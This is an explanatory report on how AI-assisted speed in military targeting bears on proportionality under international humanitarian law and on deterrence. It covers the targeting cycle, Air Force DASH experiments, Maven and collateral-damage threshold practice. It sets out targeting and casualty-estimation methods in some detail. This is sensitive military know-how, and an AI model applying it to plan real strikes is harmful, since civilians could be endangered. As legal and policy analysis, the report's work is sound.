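# How AI-enabled speed affects proportionality and deterrence in military operations

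## Background: attack decisions, the two doctrines and what AI speeds up

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, suggest weapons and attacks, and interpret warnings of an enemy's moves. Work that once took a staff hours or days can now take minutes or seconds. This speed affects two doctrines that developed when decisions were slower. Proportionality limits the harm that an attack, or a state's armed response to an attack, may cause. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack, and it depends on the opponent having time to understand a threat and respond to it.

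The software involved is mostly AI decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets, attacks or responses to a person who decides. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, AI has become integral to modernising targeting in the forces of the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the US military uses one decision support system, Palantir's Maven, in all its regional commands.

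### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the staff process that starts with a commander's aims, then covers choosing and checking targets, striking them and assessing the results. The United States and NATO both divide it into six phases. The most detailed public account is the US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018). In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The Pentagon has not released the new text, so the 2018 edition is still the latest available to the public.

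Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds attack drones and their warheads. A clinic stands across the road.

In phase 1 the commander sets objectives, such as halving the enemy's drone attacks within a month, along with target priorities, criteria for identifying a target, and rules on who may validate one. AI contributes little to this phase so far. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judge its use for higher-order aims to be more aspiration than fact.

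Phase 2, target development, takes the warehouse from suspected to validated target. Analysts first study the enemy's drone force as a system to judge how much the warehouse contributes to it, how long the enemy could carry on without the warehouse and how quickly the enemy could replace it. They collect intelligence on the building in an electronic folder. If the building is easy to misjudge, or may also serve civilians, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Under *JP 3-60*, a staff should not vet every target, because the agencies lack the capacity, and an agency's doubts do not remove the commander's authority to strike. A board or similar body then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, and the clinic belongs on it. The validated warehouse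 then competes with other targets for a place on a prioritised list, which may be longer than the available forces can work through.

AI probably saves the most time in this second phase. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings, and language models sort intercepted messages. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product that merges data from satellites, radars, ships' identification signals and social media posts, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Other software nominates people as possible targets because their daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. But if software doubles the number of candidates while the agencies' vetting capacity stays the same, a smaller share of candidates can get the extra look.

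In phase 3 the staff choose a weapon. Specialists enter the building's size, shape and hardness and the bomb's release height and angle of fall into a model that estimates the likely damage. Trained and certified staff then estimate collateral damage, including what the blast would do to the clinic. These estimates often leave out secondary explosions, which is a serious gap when the building is full of warheads. Much of this work was already computational long before current AI systems. Chatbots that propose munitions are newer, and Blanchard and Bruun note that a US company has advertised one. They also report suggestions that AI could improve collateral damage estimates by mapping critical infrastructure. The US manual forbids staff to decide on a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and the most sensitive cases go to the secretary of defense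 or the president.

Phase 4 is the commander's decision, followed by the assignment of aircraft or other forces. Intelligence officers should get another chance to raise concerns then, especially if much time has passed since the board validated the target. The choices made in phase 2 have already settled which targets the commander sees and in what order, even though phase 4 is what people usually picture when they think of a human approving a strike.

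Crews plan and fly the mission in phase 5. AI can help them follow a moving target or find an available weapon. Israel reportedly uses a system called "Where's Daddy?" that draws on phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. In phase 6, analysts assess the damage, increasingly with software that compares images, and may recommend striking the warehouse again.

All this describes deliberate targeting, which a staff plans ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up too late for that, such as a moving missile launcher. The staff may know such a target in less detail before attacking it, but the legal requirements are the same. Even a strike that takes minutes can depend on months of earlier work. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* warns of "considerable lead-in times" for detailed analysis and specialist advice, and makes preparation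 a priority before operations begin.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The Pentagon uses the same definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both are used in the execution phase. Decision support systems, which do not fire weapons, can be used at any stage of the cycle.

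An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to an attack only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore see the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output as the safeguard.

A system can move between the two with a switch or an order. In the Patriot air defence system's manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage; in its automatic mode, the system engages by itself. The US company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission alone, though the company's chief executive says an operator makes the final decision. The new US doctrine may blur the distinction further. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a technology company's blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting,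 quotes a reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Without the full text, it is hard to know whether "actions" means attacks or something much less serious.

It is unclear how much protection a human decision-maker provides. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Either can lead to a bad decision, and correcting one may worsen the other. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems do more than assist people, because they help determine which targets people identify, select and nominate. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans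 can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly worried that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Wood and colleagues caution that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another, so supporters and critics alike have to name the system and its task.

### The law on each attack

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of proportionality in attack, Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so whether a strike was lawful under the rule depends on what could have been expected beforehand,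 not on how many civilians it killed. The rule sets no ratio or maximum number of deaths.

Article 57 sets out what an attacker has to do beforehand. It opens with constant care, the continuing duty to spare civilians throughout military operations, which applies well before anyone has a particular attack in mind. The precautions in attack follow. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
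- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive harm.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

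Precautions therefore come before the proportionality judgement. In the warehouse case, the attacker first checks that the drones are there, then looks for ways to reduce harm, such as using a smaller bomb or striking at night when the clinic is closed. The attacker then weighs only the remaining harm against the military advantage. An attacker who could easily have waited until night but didn't may have broken Article 57 even if the expected deaths were not excessive. Several of these steps take time, which is why the speed of the cycle matters to the law.

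Much of this depends on the word "feasible", which many states read as whatever is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances ruling at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Those circumstances include the time available, so a unit under fire can check less than a staff planning next week's strikes. Lawyers disagree about whether time pressure excuses weaker checks when a force has imposed that pressure on itself.

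These judgements are usually assessed by asking what a reasonable commander, competent and acting in good faith, would have decided on the information available. The term "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Protocol. Courts and military lawyers developed the standard, and in 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal described it as that of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the available information. Commanders are not judged with hindsight, but they can be faulted for failing to look at information that was easily available. NATO has a similar standard for buildings with both military and civilian uses. Commanders decide in good faith, on what they know at the time, whether the building is a military objective, and then assess proportionality separately.

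Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" leave much room for judgement. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military use of AI will make some of these indeterminate elements more objective. That would be an improvement only if the elements that software can measure are the ones that matter in a given attack.

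More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but they are still bound by customary international law, which arises from the general practice that states accept as law. In its 2005 study of custom, the International Committee of the Red Cross counted proportionality in attack, constant care and the precautions of Article 57 as customary. The United States and Israel accept as custom the ban on excessive harm and the duty to take feasible precautions. But the United States has denied that custom includes the duty to choose, from several objectives, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least, and states say little about what constant care requires beyond the specific precautions.

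### The other rule called proportionality

A separate rule governs a state's resort to force. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter (unrelated to Article 51 of the Protocol) preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. The Charter does not mention proportionality, but the International Court of Justice treats it as a customary condition of that right. Under this condition, a state's armed response must not exceed what is needed to stop or repel the attack.

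A state can satisfy one rule and break the other. If a country loses a patrol boat to a single missile and replies by destroying 300 remote military bases, with no civilian casualties, each strike may pass the test of proportionality in attack while the campaign as a whole goes far beyond what self-defence required. If the country instead hits only the launcher that fired the missile, while a school bus is passing, the response is modest as self-defence but the attack may still be unlawful. The commander or staff officer who approves a target usually judges the risk to civilians. The scale of the response is mainly a matter for political leaders, who cannot judge it from a collateral damage estimate.

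### Deterrence

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example with air defences or with forces that could sink an invasion fleet on its way. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening a painful response, which need not stop the attack. Both depend on what the opponent believes. A capability can't deter an opponent that doesn't know about it, and a threat works badly if the opponent expects to be punished whatever it does.

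Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of punishment, so it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this ability because they are hard for an enemy to find all at once. When both sides have it and expect to keep it, neither gains much by going first. Strategic stability is a situation in which no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Fear can undo it as well as ambition, because leaders who think they will lose their weapons within minutes have a reason to use them early, even if the enemy has no intention of attacking.

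### Three kinds of speed

People who argue about speed in war often conflate the time each decision takes, the number of decisions per day and the time the opponent has to respond. AI can change any one of these without changing the others.

Most military statements about speed describe the time taken per decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools could reduce processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. He was speaking of sifting data, and added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A faster search does not speed up the whole decision in the same proportion. Suppose that finding a target takes ten hours and checking it takes two. If software cuts the search to a minute, the total falls from twelve hours to about two. Nearly all of the remaining time is spent on checking, so a commander who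 wants to go even faster will have to shorten the checks.

The number of decisions per day depends on how many people and machines work in parallel and how fast each works. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but each decision may have taken longer, since many teams can work at once and can prepare targets long before a war.

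The number of targets still matters because people have to check them. Fifty reviewers each working a twelve-hour shift can spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but only about seven minutes on each of 5,000. A longer list also contains more mistakes, even if the system is just as accurate. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, a list of 1,000 contains 20 mistakes and a list of 5,000 contains 100.

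The time an opponent has to respond matters most for deterrence, and it can be short even when the attacker decided slowly. A government may plan a strike for months and carry it out with missiles that arrive in ten minutes. It may also decide within an hour to send troops to a border, which leaves its neighbour days to respond. AI can also give the side that uses it more time. If a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive and software reads the radar data in two minutes where analysts needed ten, leaders have eight more minutes to question the warning, telephone the other capital or wait for a second sensor. They gain no extra time if they have already arranged to respond eight minutes sooner.

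## The case that faster targeting can satisfy proportionality

Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol set no minimum time for deciding on an attack. A staff that takes every feasible precaution and weighs the remaining harm has complied even if this took four minutes, and spending four hours may not make up for skipping an easy check. Because the law judges commanders on the information available to them, a tool that shows them more of it in the same time ought to help. Defenders of fast, AI-assisted targeting start from these points and add that software can do parts of the work better than tired or frightened people.

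### What the law requires of a fast decision

Michael Schmitt, a law professor with a post at the US Military Academy, applied this reasoning to two Israeli decision support systems in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Gospel suggests buildings that may be military objectives, and Schmitt describes Lavender as a database on people who may belong to armed groups. Press reports alleged that officers sometimes approved Lavender's output in 20 seconds. Schmitt replies that the figure means little by itself, because this review is one step among several and the time needed depends on the target. Staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but they need far more effort to establish that someone who isn't fighting at the moment is a lawful target.

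Schmitt mainly argues that a force with many sensors collects more than its analysts can read, and that overlooked or misrouted intelligence contributes significantly to targeting errors. In the warehouse case, an intercepted call from last Tuesday might suggest that the enemy has moved the drones elsewhere. An analyst with 400 reports to read may never reach it. Software that gathers everything about the building can show the analyst the call at once, and the analyst can use the saved hours to check whether the drones have moved. Schmitt adds that software refreshes its information faster than people do, which lowers the risk of acting on stale data.

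The benefit to proportionality is less direct. As Schmitt describes them, neither Gospel nor Lavender estimates collateral damage, and staff deal with that later. But better information about a target helps planners limit the harm. If they learn that the drones are all at the north end of the warehouse, they may be able to use a smaller bomb and leave the clinic intact. Schmitt even thinks it arguable that a force with such a system would, in some circumstances, breach its duty to take feasible precautions by not using it.

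Feasibility depends partly on the time available, so if software frees an hour, any check that fits into that hour becomes practicable. On this reading, faster software raises the standard a commander must meet. A commander could answer that feasibility also depends on military considerations, and that the war effort needs the hour for another strike.

Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used either system. He relied on press reports, Israeli military statements, his own experience and conversations with targeting experts. He also makes the benefit conditional on the software being accurate. This condition is important because if a filter wrongly discards the intercepted call, the analyst is worse informed than before and has no sign that anything is missing. Analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a Gospel suggestion, but doing so takes time.

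Schmitt assumes that a person makes the decision. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues that the law does not currently require this. He studied what states had said in international talks on autonomous weapons and found no agreement that a person must select and engage targets. He thinks the law should demand the best possible application of its rules, whether or not a human could achieve it. Paul Ney, the US Defense Department's general counsel, took a similar position in 2019, when he said that human control can help to implement the law but should not be "an end in itself".

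Jensen's companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), argues that each clause of Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a person must perform it. Jensen argues that people would still be answerable for a machine's mistakes, because the duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the senior commanders who send a system into battle. He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof of a kind of attack that armed forces have long accepted. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather and releases a bomb without ever seeing what it will hit. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and made no legal assessment, and relies on the staff who validated the target, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system.

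The example shows that the last person in the chain need not do the legal analysis. But in Ekelhof's account a targeting cell with a lawyer had already done it, so the example does little to support removing people from the analysis altogether. Jensen's argument from disagreement among states would settle the matter only if human judgement had to enter the law as a new rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the law already requires it, because existing rules require context-specific judgements by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. In its view, AI decision support systems, as well as weapons, must leave people able to make those judgements. Even *Rethinking Meaningful Human Control* (2020), which questions whether human control always helps compliance, calls the idea "deeply embedded" in the law.

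Jensen's own claim is also conditional, because he says a state may field an autonomous weapon only if the weapon can apply the rule of proportionality, and he thinks it unclear what future technology will allow. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says a system needs precisely labelled examples to learn which attacks are proportionate. But the law may be vague on purpose, so that people can use their judgement and others can contest it afterwards.

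Defenders of fast decision support do not need most of this argument, since a person still approves the attack. They need only Jensen's narrower point that what matters legally is the quality of the analysis, and that a longer human decision has no legal value in itself. They can also argue that a staff may do much of its deliberating in advance. As *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* explains, developers have to turn legal rules into technical parameters before software can use them. A staff could decide in peacetime how recent an image must be, or how many independent sources must confirm a target, and have the software enforce those requirements during operations. Such parameters work for checks that can be specified beforehand, but they are less useful for judging whether destroying a particular warehouse justifies the expected loss of life.

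### Mistakes that people make without AI

Slow, human targeting also kills civilians by mistake. In October 2015 a US gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Software can compare two sets of coordinates in a fraction of a second without AI, so Kunduz is better evidence for automating the safeguards than for speeding up the search for targets.

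Time pressure makes such errors more likely. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, uses the example of the American F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. It cites research in which fighters under time pressure fell prey to biases and failed to evaluate all the relevant information. The article suggests that autonomous weapons could in theory help people who have to decide in such conditions. Software that gives a pilot a clear answer with two minutes to spare relieves the pressure. But the same research also supports an argument against speed, because software can create time pressure by sending a reviewer a new target every two minutes.

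In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that many objections to autonomous weapons rest on an unexamined belief that humans make better decisions. Critics often compare a flawed machine with an ideal commander, when the real alternative is a tired officer with incomplete information. In a reply to Heller, Marta Bo (2025) shifts the question to how people and machines perform together. Her comparison is more useful for decision support systems, because the attack results from both what the software proposes and what the person does with it. Schmitt sees a risk of both automation bias and algorithm aversion, with aversion a particular risk among commanders.

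### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second, DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, tested the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched battle management crews work without help, then built and tested tools for them during the two-week event. The Air Force compared the crews' speed, quantity and quality of work with and without the tools, while one of its research units, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected data on the operators' performance and workload.

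According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the experiment, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". It might, for example, pair a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy. Claude partly blamed the short development time, and said that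 people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

That checking can consume much of the time saved. The official account mentions a case in which 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 per cent. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and at 70 per cent validity 90 of those would be faulty. Nobody would read all 300, so it matters a great deal whether the software ranks the sound plans first.

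DASH-3, in September 2025, was more ambitious. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour to solve problems that required whole courses of action, meaning sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Tools from six companies worked on the same kinds of problem. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning cases where the software made things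 up.

The Air Force scored the experiment itself, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. He acknowledged the experiment's limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them work outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, everyone used unclassified approximations of the real networks and data, which were unfamiliar to the operators. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the 97 per cent score had reformatted all the data and translated the written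 guidance so that its software could process them.

So the comparison is between the best of six tools, working from carefully prepared data, and people doing unfamiliar work in a hurry. Neither account gives the other five tools' scores, the number of plans scored or the exact test of viability. It is also unclear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. An experienced staff with its own equipment would probably have done better than 48 per cent. Weather could have worsened the software's results, given what happened in DASH-2, but the simulation did not fully include it and the organisers added its effects by hand.

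Even so, the gap is large, and some of the handicaps are realistic, since staffs in a war also face unfamiliar problems under stress and forget what they read. DASH-3 is decent evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people without a loss of tactical quality, but it is weaker evidence about a complete operation. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

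The Air Force has since tried to join the steps together. In May 2026 it ran an experiment that combined several AI tools, according to the news site DefenseScoop. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported that decisions were again faster. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covered another round that September.

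### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The other figure supporters often cite comes from the US Army. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises.

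Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. Maven made this possible by giving the corps's staff direct access to satellite data, highlighting images for analysts to review, and passing each target electronically from the analyst to the decision-maker, then to the firing unit, and back for damage assessment. Without Maven, much of that work is manual, and errors can enter at each handover.

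The hundredfold saving in staff is the strongest part of the case for reinvestment. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, an army could assign another 200 solely to verification and civilian harm and still need only about a ninth of the earlier staff. Probasco gives no indication that the corps did this, and its aim was efficiency. Army leaders hoped units would later make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike or reject a target. At that rate, 20 people could give each decision an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

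The comparison also does not establish how accurate the targeting was. Scarlet Dragon exercises range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and Probasco left out operational details because the system is in use. Soldiers told her team that an algorithm's performance had dropped as the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts. The models have probably improved a great deal since then, but a cell can match an earlier one's efficiency while passing on more mistakes.

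### Whether the saved time reaches civilians

The published DASH results measure speed, the number of options and tactical validity, but not civilian harm. A plan to bomb a warehouse at noon, when the clinic across the road is full, could score full marks if it had the right weapon, enough fuel and a safe route. A plan to strike at two in the morning might score no better. To distinguish the two plans, an evaluator would have to score expected civilian deaths, and then check whether the staff had overlooked a way to reduce them. DASH-2 also began after the target had been identified, so it did not test the step at which staff may mistake a civilian for a fighter.

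The case for speed therefore depends on how a staff uses the time it saves. By the DASH-3 figures, software saves about 18 minutes per plan. The staff planning the warehouse strike could use that time to request new drone footage, ask an aid organisation about the clinic's opening hours or compare two smaller bombs, but they could also use it to plan the next strike. Henley's account hints at both uses. A Canadian participant hoped that AI would free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare", while Henley stressed that commanders working against the clock would have more options. After DASH-2, Ohlund had praised the prospect of pursuing several attacks at once.

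Time saved on one job can't always be used for another. A tool that drafts flight plans frees planners, who may not be qualified to judge whether a man in a video is carrying a rifle or a length of pipe. It also doesn't free the drone needed to watch a building. Faster computers can't shorten some checks. To learn when a clinic empties, for example, someone has to observe it for at least a day. Faster searching can still help by finding a warehouse on Monday instead of Thursday, which leaves three days to watch it if the commander is willing to wait.

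There is some evidence that the time saved has gone toward striking more targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets that US forces could strike on the first day of the war with Iran. Keeping the checks as thorough would have taken ten times as many hours of review. Staffs may have done many of those checks before the war, so the increase doesn't prove that they got worse.

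## The case that proportionality needs time for deliberation

A staff that strikes ten times as many targets may be failing in its legal duties even if it makes no more mistakes per strike. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo and Taylor Woodcock of the T.M.C. Asser Institute have made this case most fully. They argue that people do much of the legal work during the pauses in the targeting cycle. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) call these pauses friction, the space in which verification, doubt and legal assessment happen. If they are right, using software to remove the pauses also reduces compliance with the law.

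### Why "excessive" resists calculation

Proportionality in attack cannot be checked by measurement, as a speed limit can, because expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage share no unit. Suppose that bombing a warehouse would destroy 60 drones and probably kill two patients in a clinic across the road. There is no fixed rate for weighing drones against patients' lives. Whether the attack is proportionate also depends on facts outside both figures, such as whether the enemy is about to launch the drones at a city, and whether the district has another clinic.

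*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2026) treats the proportionality assessment as a qualitative judgement that a commander must make case by case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the Protocol likewise gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", to be guided by common sense and good faith. Dorsey also reads "injury to civilians" broadly enough to include mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods, which a model that counts only deaths will miss. Dorsey uses the term quantification fallacy for the belief that measurable inputs can capture all of this.

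The order of the steps matters too. The law puts precautions before proportionality, but Dorsey thinks that military practice over the past 25 years has weakened this order, so that staffs concentrate more on how much harm they can justify and less on how to avoid it. If the estimate for the clinic is six deaths, and the officer in charge may approve up to ten, the strike looks acceptable, and the staff might never ask whether it could wait until the clinic closes.

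Software can make this more likely through what Woodcock and Dorsey call a choice architecture, the way a system presents options and so influences the choice. A screen might show three ranked ways to bomb the warehouse at noon, with the expected deaths beside each. The commander can choose among the three, but waiting until night isn't on the list. The first number on the screen can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. A commander who has seen "six", and then learns that the clinic is holding a vaccination day, might raise the estimate to eight when 18 would be closer. Dorsey argues this from general psychology, which is plausible, but does not test it on commanders.

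None of the three scholars objects to calculation itself. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that decision support systems can help a staff understand the battlefield better and may help protect civilians. The paper cites two writers on the ICRC's law blog who say that such systems can give valuable input to legally required decisions but should never replace human judgement. Schmitt also assumes that a person decides. The disagreement is about whether someone who receives a large amount of input quickly is still exercising judgement.

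Schmitt also argues that software keeps data fresher. Woodcock and Dorsey, writing after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, argue that software can also turn an outdated database entry into a proposed attack before anyone corrects it. Both claims can be true, since the outcome depends on whether someone is updating the database.

A qualitative judgement need not take long. People make them in seconds, and an experienced commander who already knows the facts may need only a minute to decide about the 60 drones. Finding out the facts and looking for alternatives usually takes longer, so the case for deliberation is stronger for precautions than for the weighing itself. A force could do much of this slower work before a target reaches the commander. Dorsey answers that circumstances change, so staff have to keep reassessing their precautions until the strike. For example, the clinic may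 have extended its opening hours since staff checked last week.

### From hamlet scores to casualty thresholds

Dorsey traces the military's reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War. The US Hamlet Evaluation System scored conditions in the countryside on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The people who supplied the data relied on subjective impressions, and some of the data were manipulated, so the scores did not reflect actual conditions. The underlying mistake was to ignore whatever is hard to measure. Critics later called it the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for much of the war.

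In the same era the US military began to estimate collateral damage, at first mainly to infrastructure and later to people. In the 1990s it adopted network-centric warfare, a doctrine of linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster. After 2001 it reportedly used data on people's behaviour to choose some drone targets without knowing their names. Dorsey sees AI as an extension of this habit. This history supports the claim that AI did not create the problem, but also makes it harder to tell how much AI has added.

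The US Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for military lawyers and planners, describes how analysts estimate collateral damage in up to five levels. In the first four, they look for a combination of weapon, fuse and direction of attack that would keep civilians and civilian buildings outside the hazard area. If they find one, they stop and produce no casualty figure. Otherwise, at level five, they multiply the affected area by the estimated population density and a casualty factor.

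As an invented example, suppose the blast would reach 300 square metres of the clinic. The tables assume eight people per 100 square metres by day and one by night, and the casualty factor is 0.25. The estimate is then six casualties by day and fewer than one by night. If a vaccination day triples the number of people there, the expected number of casualties rises to 18, but the tables still give six. The briefing describes casualty estimation as "not an exact science". The method also does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors or people passing through.

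A civilian casualty threshold, or non-combatant casualty cut-off value, is the estimated number of civilian casualties at which an officer needs a superior's approval for a strike. Dorsey says the United States introduced such thresholds in 2011, but also reports a threshold of thirty in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The practice is clearly older than 2011. Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting at the Pentagon when the war began, says in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that "the magic number was 30." If a strike was expected to kill that many civilians, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush had to approve it personally. Human Rights Watch gave a similar account in its 2003 investigation of the war, but put the cut-off at more than thirty casualties.

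Two official documents also predate 2011. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) has a section headed "Collateral Damage Thresholds". The Joint Staff briefing from the same year requires approval by the president or defense secretary for targets whose effects exceed "predetermined, situation-specific threshold criteria". The term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" may have come into official use in 2011.

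According to Defense Daily, numerical thresholds became common in the later campaign against Islamic State, and the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018. The US military still estimates casualties, and the Joint Targeting School (2026), which trains US targeting staff, lists a casualty estimation worksheet among its collateral damage course materials.

A threshold for expected civilian deaths does not determine whether a strike is lawful. A strike expected to kill five civilians may be unlawful if it would destroy only a truck of spare tyres, while one expected to kill forty may be lawful if it would stop a much greater attack. Officers may come to treat everything below the threshold as permitted. The Joint Staff briefing makes this mistake easier by combining in one question whether the expected harm is excessive and whether the commander has to refer the decision to a higher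 level.

*The 'Need' for Speed*, a 2024 article by Bo and Dorsey, cites press reports that Israeli officers could accept up to 20 civilian casualties for each low-ranking Hamas target. One officer said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If these reports are accurate, a preset limit had replaced weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, however, Israeli procedure confines AI to early intelligence work, and later steps are meant to confirm that the target is military, minimise collateral damage and give legal advisers a chance to review the attack.

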